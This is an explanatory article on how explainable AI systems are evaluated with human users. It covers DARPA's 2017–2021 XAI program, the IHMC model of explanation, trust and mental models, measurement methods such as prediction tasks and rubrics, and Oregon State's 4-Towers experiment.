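# Annual user evaluations of explainable AI: measuring what people understand and when they trust

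## Why test an AI system's explanations on people?

Explainable AI (XAI) systems come with a method for explaining their outputs to people. For example, a bank's system that rejects a loan application might show the applicant which entry on the form counted most against it. A user evaluation of XAI has people work with such a system and measures what they understand about it and how much they trust it. The best-known series of these evaluations was part of the Explainable AI program that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The program scheduled three rounds of evaluation, starting in fall 2018.

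Interest in explanations grew as AI systems became harder to understand. Early systems mostly worked by logical inference and could print out their steps, but Gunning and Aha (2019) note in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users the explanation they needed. Neural networks and other modern techniques form their own internal representations from data, and people cannot read the reasons for a decision directly from them. DARPA defines explainable AI as a system that can explain its rationale, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. A system meets the last requirement only if people come to understand how it will behave.

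### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could explain the refusal with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Saliency maps are usually colored layers over photographs, but they can also be applied to an application form, with income in dark red, credit history in a paler red, and age uncolored. The applicant can see that income influenced the decision most, but not what was wrong with it.

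A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a rejected loan applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can act on this, but *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the advice holds only if the bank has not changed its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

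The bank could also describe a similar past case, such as an earlier applicant with much the same income and debts who failed to repay. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared this case-based style with several others, including one close to the counterfactual. Participants who saw the styles side by side judged the loan process less fair, and its outcome less deserved, when the explanation used a similar case. When each participant saw only one style, most of the differences disappeared. The decision was the same in every version, so examining it alone could not have shown how people would react.

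All of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one decision. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, such as a short list of rules that reproduces most of the bank's decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations when they want a particular refusal justified, and global ones when they want to check a model for bias or learn something scientific from it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an XAI method and report that most methods produce local explanations. Reading fifty of these may or may not give a loan officer a general picture of the system, and the only way to find out is to ask the officer.

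The audience also matters. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model and repair them. End users depend on the output of a system they did not build. DARPA's example was an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's recommendations to investigate further. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of XAI methods for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Of these, 53 percent had wanted explanations for debugging, 59 percent had wanted them for enhancing trust, and about 44 percent reported difficulty explaining the results to end users.

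### What a computed score leaves out

Researchers often grade explanations by computer alone. For a saliency map, a common procedure removes the parts of the input that the map marks as important, one after another, and records how quickly the model's prediction deteriorates. A fast decline suggests that the map marks what the model relied on. This procedure estimates faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. For a counterfactual, a program can count how many entries on the form would have to change to alter the output. These scores don't measure whether a person learns anything from the explanation, which also depends on what that person already knows, notices and wants to do.

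*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that more faithful explanations leave people better informed, which would allow a faithfulness score to replace tests on people. The researchers generated jagged curves for 200 participants, hid a peak or a valley in each, and presented the peaks and valleys as two classes that an AI had learned to tell apart. A colored overlay marked the part of the curve that determined the AI's answer. The researchers shifted the overlay so that it overlapped the correct part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. After twenty practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on twenty new curves.

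Participants shown fully correct overlays predicted 69 percent of the answers, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some did very well while others stayed near chance, and even with these overlays only 14 of the 51 people in the group could name the pattern that the AI supposedly used. Accuracy was 54.4 percent in the group with 70 percent overlap and 52.5 percent in the group with 55 percent overlap, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. A developer could therefore make a method considerably more faithful without helping its users. The setting was artificial, with no real AI and no background knowledge to draw on, and some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a loan office.

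Scores for counterfactual explanations also look unsafe as substitutes for people's judgments. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven standard scores for 85 counterfactuals and had 167 people rate the same explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across the whole set, only one score correlated significantly with the ratings, and the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). People seemed to prefer few and small changes when the model was classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and more comprehensive explanations when classifying levels of obesity. Combining several scores did not reliably help. With only 25 or 30 explanations per topic, the study could detect only strong relationships, but a score would need a strong relationship to people's judgments to replace them.

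### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out real tasks. If the system supports diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers check whether the explanations help the doctors catch errors. A system that gives homework hints passes if students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the machine's explanations with ones people have written for the same purpose.

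Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people instead of the specialists and gives them a simplified version of the specialists' job. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the system's output (as in the experiment with the curves), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher chooses a measurable property, such as the depth of a decision tree, and uses it as a stand-in for the quality of the explanation instead of testing the explanation on people.

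There are good reasons to use the cheaper levels of evaluation. Lay participants cost less and are easier to recruit than specialists, and abstract tasks let experimenters control the difficulty, for instance to test which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. Evaluations without participants need no approval from an ethics board. They also suit methods that are too immature to justify taking up participants' time, and situations in which an experiment on people would be unethical. Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments from the literature. Automated scores allow formal comparisons between many methods and can serve as a target during training, while critics complain that user studies are rarely replicable and that the online platforms used to run them pay badly. Some also worry that people favor simple explanations that match their expectations, and so give low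 ratings to methods that accurately capture a model's strange reasoning. In *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly argue that researchers should confirm that an explanation is technically sound before they run a user study.

These are good reasons to compute scores, but the scores still depend on evidence from people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model on people. If experiments have shown that people can follow shallow decision trees, researchers may reasonably compete to build better ones. In 2017 they listed matching stand-ins to real tasks as an open problem, and it remains one. At the 2025 seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI across 160 publications. The results of Baer and Liedeker suggest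 that even popular ones lack the human evidence to justify them.

### The IHMC model

Researchers who test explanations on people have to decide what to measure. DARPA's program based its choice on a model of how explanations work, developed by a team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothesis behind the model, which is that good and satisfying explanations enable users to develop a good mental model, their own picture of how the system works and when it succeeds or fails. According to the hypothesis, this mental model then enables them to perform well with the system and trust it appropriately.

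A loan officer, for example, might receive recommendations from her bank's AI system. Some initial instruction gives her a rough mental model of the system, and she revises it with each explanation she reads. After a few weeks, she notices that the system recommends refusing too many self-employed applicants. She starts reviewing those refusals more closely, and her decisions improve. At first she trusted or mistrusted everything the system produced, but now her trust depends on the case. Evaluators need a separate measurement for each of these stages.

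| Stage | Measurement | With the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explanation goodness: researchers who did not build the system check the explanation against set criteria | Is the reason for the refusal clear and detailed enough? |
| Satisfaction | Users rate the explanations after working with the system | Does she feel that she understands the refusals? |
| Mental model | A test of understanding, such as predicting the system's output | Can she tell which new applications it will refuse? |
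| Task performance | Success at the work that the system supports | Does she approve more of the loans that people repay? |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users follow the system when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong | Does she overturn the mistaken refusals and leave the sound ones alone? |

Any step in this chain can fail. An explanation may satisfy every item on a checklist and still be useless to the officer, because what counts as an explanation depends on her existing knowledge and her goals. If she wants to know when the system makes mistakes, a clear account of why it refused one applicant will not help her much. Satisfaction is also an uncertain guide, since people can be satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with the accuracy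 of their predictions only in the group whose explanations were fully correct.

In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of their paper, the IHMC researchers write that they intended the diagram to show where an evaluation has to measure something. They call it "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological or cognitive model. The links between its stages are hypotheses, and a study that measures only satisfaction tests none of them.

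### How often researchers test on people

Most explainable AI (XAI) papers contain no measurements on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 XAI papers. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms that suggested a test on people, such as "user evaluation". The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 described a test of their method on people. That is 0.7 percent of the total, while Suh had expected 30 to 40 percent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126 in its own account, which comes to the same percentage.

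The figure is best treated as a minimum, because the search excluded workshop papers and missed papers that included a user study but did not mention it in the abstract or used other words for it. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

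Surveys that examine the papers themselves report higher shares with user studies. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five evaluated explanations with users, and one in three offered only individual examples that looked convincing. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer set questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88 percent of 25 spot checks. By this count, 11 percent of the papers included a user study and 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the survey did not include. For machine learning research, between one paper in ten and one in five seems a fairer estimate than one in 140.

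Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many relied on college students, who may have little in common with the pilots or doctors who would eventually use such systems. Some evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies fell short on basics such as a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether participants would have done just as well with no explanation.

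## How were DARPA's yearly user evaluations organized?

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017. As the program closed, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA had planned two phases. For the first 18 months, each team of developers would test its system on a problem of its own choice. For the remaining 30 months, a government evaluator would give all the teams common problems so that DARPA could compare their technologies. The first phase went roughly as planned, but DARPA appears to have dropped the common problems in the second.

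### Developers, psychologists and evaluator

Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems. Each team included both machine learning researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction, because it had to produce an explainable model and an interface that presents the explanations to users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2016 presentation to prospective bidders, program manager David Gunning put a team's budget at $800,000 to $2 million a year.

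A twelfth team, led by the Florida institute IHMC, built no system. It reviewed research on explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science, and collected cases in which people explained complex systems to one another. It also advised the developers and worked out how to measure whether an explanation succeeded. This work produced the IHMC model, in which explanations improve understanding and so lead to better performance and more appropriate trust.

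DARPA reserved the role of evaluator for a government body and took no bids for it. The agency had chosen the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) by November 2017, according to the progress update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017). David Aha, who wrote the 2019 account of the program with Gunning, led the evaluation team there.

The NRL had limited control over the first evaluation. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that they would conduct it themselves and set its rules. The people who had built a system therefore also chose its test, recruited the participants and measured the outcome, though the NRL, with IHMC's help, gave them a template for their experiments. For the second phase, DARPA expected the evaluator to do most of the testing, with help from the developers. Each system would still run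 on its developers' computers, and the evaluator would use it through a web page.

### Two problem areas

Early in the program, Gunning met intelligence analysts who already worked with AI recommendations. One had to put her own name on every recommendation she forwarded, so she would be blamed for the algorithm's mistakes, Gunning recalled in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). Her problem belongs to data analysis, the first of the program's two areas. In this area, an AI system picks out items of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and the analyst decides which to report or investigate further. These systems raise many false alarms, so a useful explanation would help the analyst discard the bad recommendations.

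The second area was autonomous systems, such as drones. An operator sends the system on a mission, reviews an explanation of what it did, and then has to decide which future missions to entrust to it, including ones it was not designed for. The military had fielded few such systems, and Gunning described the work as preparation for a problem DARPA expected to have.

The two areas also covered two ways of training an AI. Systems for data analysis mostly learn from examples that people have labeled. Autonomous systems often use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions in a simulator and gets a reward for good results. An explanation of a data analysis system usually concerns one classification, while an explanation of an autonomous system may have to cover a long sequence of decisions.

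Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. Gunning and Aha list the test problems that they selected for the first phase:

| Team | Area | Main test problems in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Driving simulation, the strategy game StarCraft II, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Atari games, StarCraft II, detecting pedestrians, recognizing activities in video |
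| UCLA | Both | A household robot in virtual reality, driving in a video game, scenes from a network of cameras |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | A purpose-built strategy game, StarCraft II |
| PARC | Autonomy | Simulated drone flights |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Simple simulated environments, the electrical grid, service robots, educational software |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Questions about images and movies |
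| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Data analysis | Recognizing activities in cooking and laboratory videos with text |
| Texas A&M | Data analysis | Social media posts, news articles, images |
| Rutgers | Data analysis | Images, collections of text, events in movies |

Few of these problems resemble military work. The program was unclassified, and DARPA had told bidders that their first test problems did not have to relate to defense. The teams mostly chose tasks that an ordinary person could learn quickly, which made it much easier to find participants.

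### The schedule

The 2016 plan included three levels of testing, which differed in cost and frequency. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they could collect some human judgments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, they would run a more intensive evaluation in which people performed complex tasks with the system.

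Research began in May 2017. A year later, the teams demonstrated early versions of their systems and presented results from pilot studies, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The first full evaluation took place in the fall of 2018, a few months later than planned in the call for proposals, and the teams presented their results at a program meeting that winter. The schedule included two more evaluations at twelve-month intervals. The teams were to deliver reusable software at the end of the program.

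Holding evaluations yearly let developers use what they learned from one to improve their technology before the next. Gunning told TechTalks that the teams would spend the remaining two and a half years doing this and finding out which techniques were ready for practical use. The most promising techniques would then go into separate engineering projects for defense applications.

### One evaluation, step by step

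One group in the first phase had trained a simulated autonomous system to find lost hikers in a national park and had to explain the system's decisions. This problem can illustrate the procedure Gunning and Aha describe.

The team first trained its model and measured its performance without involving users. In this case, it might count how many hikers the system found and compare the result with existing systems. This check was necessary because Gunning and Aha saw a tension between performance and explainability. Deep learning is often the most accurate method but among the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easier to explain but often less accurate. A team could therefore produce clear explanations for a system that performed worse.

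Next, the team connected the model to its explanation interface, recruited participants, taught them the task and had them work with the system. An operator in the hiker study might watch several searches and then decide whether to send the system into a different part of the park.

The NRL's framework included four conditions. In the no-explanation condition, participants used the explainable system but saw only its decisions. In the full-explanation condition, the system explained every recommendation, decision and action. In the partial-explanation condition, the team removed some of the explanations or their features to find out which parts made a difference. In the control condition, participants did the task with a standard, state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

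The no-explanation and control conditions look alike to participants because neither offers reasons, but they are baselines for different comparisons. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators find 80 of 100 hikers with the standard system, 74 with the explainable system when the team hides its explanations, and 82 when the team shows them. The explanations help operators find eight more hikers, but an organization that replaced its standard system would gain only two, because the explainable model is weaker on its own. A team that left out the control condition would miss this weakness, and one that ran only the control and full-explanation conditions might wrongly conclude from the gain of two that the explanations hardly mattered.

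In TechTalks, Gunning described the first evaluation more simply. Each team would show users the system without explanations and take measurements, then repeat the measurements with explanations, using either the same people or a different group. The same people would have had practice by the second round, and a different group might be better or worse at the task from the start. The choice can also change the result, as it did in the loan study by Binns and colleagues.

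After the sessions, the team compared the measurements across conditions and reported to DARPA, which planned to combine the results of all eleven teams into one document. Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research worked with Aha to write a report on the first-phase evaluations. The report is dated May 2019, about half a year after the tests.

### The five measurement categories

The first-phase framework had five categories of measurement, which correspond to the stages of the IHMC model. They differ somewhat from the list DARPA published in 2016, before IHMC joined the program.

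| Category | DARPA's 2016 list | Framework for the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Absent | Features of the explanation, checked against set criteria |
| Explanation satisfaction | Users rate clarity and usefulness | Users rate completeness, usefulness, accuracy and satisfaction |
| Mental model | Understanding of single decisions, the overall model, and its strengths and weaknesses; predicting what it will do and how to intervene | Understanding of the system; predicting its behavior in new situations |
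| Task performance | Better decisions, plus artificial tasks to diagnose understanding | Success at the tasks that the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Appropriate future use and trust | Knowing when to trust the system and when not to |
| Correctability | Finding and correcting the system's errors, as extra credit | Absent |

The 2016 list ran roughly from easy to difficult. DARPA thought most machine learning techniques of the time would not be able to let users correct a system's mistakes, so it counted this ability only as extra credit. The later framework left it out, which narrowed the evaluations to what people understood about a system and what they did with it without changing it.

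The treatment of artificial tasks, or proxy tasks, also changed. In 2016, DARPA's "task performance" category covered both the work the system was meant to support and artificial decisions that researchers would add to diagnose a user's understanding. The framework for the first phase counted only the real work as task performance. This is better, because someone can do well on an artificial task without making better decisions on the job.

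A rise in average trust would not have met the program's goal if people had also become more willing to accept the system's mistakes.

The categories left teams much freedom. In its call for proposals, DARPA described measuring explanations as itself a research problem and asked developers to propose their own methods for the first phase. Two teams could therefore both report on mental models after giving participants quite different tests.

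### Who took part

About 12,700 people participated in the program's user studies. Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* counts about 1,900 of them as supervised, meaning a researcher guided them through the experiment in person or over a video call. The other 10,800 did an experiment alone, for example on Mechanical Turk. Only about 15 percent of participants had a researcher who could notice if they misunderstood the task.

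The total combines many separate studies and is less impressive when divided among them. An even split would give each of the eleven teams about 1,150 participants, including about 170 with supervision. If each team had then divided its participants equally among three evaluations with four conditions each, every condition would have had around a hundred people, about 14 of them supervised. Real studies will have varied widely around these averages. DARPA had advised bidders that small pilots were fine at first and that larger samples would matter later.

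The early participants also differed from DARPA's intended users, who were experts in the subject matter with no expertise in AI, such as experienced analysts. Gunning said that most teams in the first phase recruited Mechanical Turk workers or college students. DARPA had planned to use Mechanical Turk as a cheaper and more frequent supplement to the yearly evaluations, but many of the participants in the yearly evaluations themselves came from it. DARPA did not plan to compare users with different levels of expertise, but it promised to select people with average expertise in the problem area for the second phase.

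Gunning expected the later tests to come closer to real military scenarios and to involve military personnel. The tests might give participants unclassified satellite video similar to what intelligence analysts use. The PARC team, which worked on simulated drone flights, planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system.

How far this happened is unclear, because Turek separates participants by supervision and gives no figure for service members. The presentation does mention one group of civilian specialists, radiologists, who tested a system from Rutgers and GE Healthcare that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images and explains its diagnosis by showing similar cases. Collapsed lungs are a common battlefield injury, so the problem was relevant to the military even though the setting was a hospital. Some later studies therefore included the kind of expert DARPA had in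 mind, but 85 percent of participants worked unsupervised, so most of the program's evidence probably comes from members of the public.

### Two rounds of ethics review

Before a team could spend any DARPA money on research with human participants, two bodies had to approve the study. The first was an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks the ethics of such research for a university or company. The team sent it a protocol describing the participants, the risks and benefits of taking part, and how the team would recruit participants, obtain their consent, and collect and analyze data. The staff involved also had to complete training in protecting research participants.

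The study then went to the Defense Department for a second, headquarters-level review. DARPA warned bidders that the first review could take one to three months and the second another three to six, for a total of four to nine months.

The wait for approval of a study protocol was long for a yearly cycle. The teams were due to present the results of the first evaluation in February 2019, and the next evaluation was due about a year after the first. A team that responded to its results by designing a new study and submitting the protocol in March could have expected approval between July and December. Approval near the end of that range would have come too late for a fall evaluation. Teams therefore had good reason to settle on a design early and keep it, even if the previous round had revealed a better one.

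Under the 2016 plan, developers would have had less of this work in the second phase, because the evaluator would have obtained the ethics approvals, found the participants and analyzed the data for all the teams.

### What changed in the second phase

DARPA had wanted common test problems from the start. It asked bidders to avoid problems that suited only their own project, and Gunning suggested in 2016 that the common problems might grow into an open international competition. The evaluator would have tested existing machine learning techniques on each problem to provide a shared baseline. By November 2017, Gunning had a list of candidate problems in four groups: answering questions about images and video, recognizing activities, playing strategy games and controlling vehicles.

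DARPA seems to have reduced the evaluator's planned role before it dropped the common problems. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an interview from the first phase, Gunning still expected common problems but said that each team would run its own yearly experiments on them, much as in the first phase. In January 2019, after the first evaluation, he told TechTalks that the program would settle on four or five common problems. Gunning and Aha's summer 2019 article no longer mentions them. It says that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems for the second phase, and its schedule labels that phase "Government Evaluations", where earlier versions had "Comparative Evaluations".

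DARPA appears to have dropped the common problems by the summer of 2019, possibly because the program's systems were so varied. Oregon State was explaining an AI's moves in a strategy game, Texas A&M was explaining why a classifier had flagged a news story, and Rutgers was choosing examples that would teach people how a model classified images. Any single problem would have favored some of these methods and excluded others. Even four or five would have required several teams to rebuild their systems for an unfamiliar task, in a program that Gunning described as an exploration of many techniques. But without common problems, DARPA would lose its most direct way of comparing different teams' explanations.

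The program also failed to produce the computational model of explanation that DARPA had requested. The psychologists were supposed to turn theories of explanation into software that could predict how effective a given explanation would be. The call for proposals set delivery at 24 months, in the spring of 2019. In each year of the second phase, the team would then have compared the software's predictions with the user evaluation results and refined the software. A working model would have let developers discard weak explanations before recruiting participants, and the yearly evaluations would also have tested a general theory.

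By 2019, the schedule referred to a "theoretical" model instead of a computational one. IHMC produced its conceptual model and a set of measures, which the NRL used in its framework, but developers could not use either to calculate whether a particular saliency map would help a particular analyst. They still had to test the map on people.

In the final year, the evaluator introduced an Explanation Scoring System, which graded the design of each team's user study. The teams worked on different problems with different participants, so their results could not be compared directly, but the evaluator could still judge whether each study was well designed. A team could therefore earn a high score for a careful experiment even if its explanations helped nobody.

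## How is a user's understanding of an AI system measured?

Researchers can't observe a user's mental model directly, so they infer it from what the user does. Users either predict the AI's output or describe how the system works, in which case researchers compare the description with an expert's. The choice of method matters because the same person can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Predicting the AI's output

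In a prediction task, users predict what the AI will do with new cases. A loan officer might read ten applications and mark the ones she expects the system to refuse, whatever she would decide herself. The simplest score is the share of correct predictions. The task is quick, but a correct answer may be a lucky guess. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends that users also rate their confidence and explain each prediction, although someone then has to read and sort the explanations.

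A raw score means little without a baseline. Suppose an agent in a game picks the same action 70 percent of the time. A user who always guesses that action scores 70 percent without understanding when or why the agent does anything else. A user who scores 78 percent has gained 8 of the 30 points still available:

(0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.27

This user achieved about 27 percent of the possible improvement. If the agent took its most common action only half the time, the same 78 percent would amount to 56 percent of the possible improvement.

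Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this formula to measure what an explanation adds. Their baseline is the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation. A result of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative result means it misled. The formula becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If people already predict 95 percent of the answers, one more percentage point counts as 20 percent of the possible improvement.

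The selection of cases can also decide the result. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, showed 40 people clips of an AI playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man and had them predict its next move. After each clip, half the participants saw ordinary screenshots and half saw saliency maps. The average scores were similar (56.5 percent with screenshots and 58.0 percent with maps), but the groups differed on individual clips. In one, the AI could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry, while 60 percent of the map group correctly predicted down. The screenshot group did better on another clip, so a different set of ten clips could have favored either group.

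In the counterfactual form of the task, the researcher changes a case that the user has already seen. For example, the user might know that the system refused an applicant who earns £30,000, and have to predict what it would do if the applicant earned £40,000. In a counterfactual explanation, the system would provide that answer. The task tests whether the user knows which parts of the input matter, and researchers score it like any other prediction task.

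The weak point of testing predictions on changed cases is the choice of changes. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time misses how features interact, while random changes can produce patients whose medical records make no sense. If the new case is too different from the original, a correct prediction may depend more on general knowledge than on the explanation.

### Asking users to describe the system

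A user's predictions reveal little about why they expect a certain output. Researchers need the user's own account to learn that, and *Measures for explainable AI* reviews several ways to get one.

In teach-back, users explain the system in their own words, as if to a new colleague. Their explanations can provide detailed evidence but take a long time to transcribe and analyze, and people may understand more than they can put into words. In a diagramming task, users draw the system's parts and label the connections between them, for example that one thing causes another. Diagrams also take time to make, though software helps.

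Guided retrospection takes place after the user has worked with the system. The researcher may replay the session and ask what the user was thinking, or ask in what circumstances the system might make a bad decision. The quality of the answers depends heavily on the questions and the interviewer's skill.

Researchers can also test understanding by asking users to find flaws. In one version, researchers plant mistakes in an explanation of the system and see whether users notice them. People may miss a planted mistake because they explain away anything that conflicts with their simpler picture of the system. In another version, users look for faults in the AI's own reasoning. The Oregon State team later used this version in work that Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarize in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. They scored users by precision, the share of reported flaws that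 were real, and recall, the share of real flaws that users found. If an AI has ten known flaws and a user reports eight, six of them real, precision is 75 percent and recall is 60 percent. Researchers need both numbers because a user could find every flaw by objecting to everything. They also need a reliable list of the flaws.

Most of these methods also improve the understanding they measure. People learn by explaining things to themselves, so a participant who regularly describes the system during a study may understand it better than an ordinary user. Researchers can limit this by asking for the description only at the end, and by giving the no-explanation group the same task.

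### Scoring free answers

Researchers can score a written or spoken answer by counting its propositions, meaning single statements that connect two concepts. The IHMC researchers illustrate this with a car's cruise control. In the expert's account, a control unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet, calculates the car's speed, and controls a motor connected to the accelerator. The researchers break the full account into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as "control unit calculates car speed". A user's answer that contains three of the six propositions is 50 percent complete.

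This count ignores mistakes, so a user who adds four false statements to the three correct ones still scores 50 percent, unless the researcher counts errors separately. It also gives every proposition the same weight. The position of the magnet counts as much as the calculation of speed, although a driver can use cruise control without knowing about the magnet.

A rubric gives more points to the most important ideas in an answer. The researchers have to decide which ideas those are, so two teams could give the same answer different marks. Usually, at least two people independently score a sample of the answers to check that they apply the rubric the same way.

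Both approaches need a correct account of how the system works to compare with the user's. An engineer can write one for cruise control, but even the developers of a neural network may have to investigate before they can explain why it behaves as it does.

Because each method has gaps, *Measures for explainable AI* advises researchers to use more than one. It cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. To save effort, it suggests collecting detailed accounts from only 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of their mental models matches their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. Even 12 people seem too few to justify dropping a measurement, since only a correlation above roughly 0.58 would be statistically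 significant. The program of the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) still lists as an open question whether results from these methods can be meaningfully compared, even within one study.

### The 4-Towers experiment

Oregon State, one of DARPA's developer teams, tested understanding by having the same people make predictions and write descriptions. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of these, 97 had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games.

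The team built a simple strategy game, called 4-Towers, because commercial ones offer so many possible moves that participants would have noticed different decisions. An AI agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant contains an object, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city, and at every decision point the agent has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or its friends are damaged.

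The agent separately estimates how many future points each attack would bring from six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and picks the attack with the highest total. This design allowed explanations through reward bars, which showed the six estimates for each possible attack, and saliency maps, which highlighted the objects and properties that most influenced an estimate, such as a fort's remaining health.

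The team divided participants into four conditions of about 30 people each: no explanation, saliency maps only, reward bars only, and both. After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, participants studied the map, predicted which quadrant the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their condition provided. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the rest. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote what Dodge and colleagues call a "rulebook", a description of how the agent made its decisions.

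The researchers scored the rulebooks with a rubric that gave 25 percent for each of the agent's four basic concepts, such as its aim of maximizing its score. Participants earned a little extra for finer points, such as mentioning that the agent cared about its future score, and lost a little for errors. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed more than 80 percent of the time. One of them then coded the rest. Changing the size of the small bonuses and deductions hardly affected the comparison between conditions.

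Participants who saw both explanations wrote significantly better rulebooks than those who saw none (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When the researchers combined conditions, the 4-Towers participants who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

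Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Some of this advantage may come from the tutorial's wording, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. But the bars also revealed a less obvious fault. The agent predicted penalties for hitting friends even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed more useful for noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen them.

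The predictions showed a much less clear pattern. With four quadrants, random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. At four of the decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could help little. At some others, every group did worse than chance. In one case, 77 percent of participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened a friend, but the agent attacked a different enemy. No group improved over the 14 decisions.

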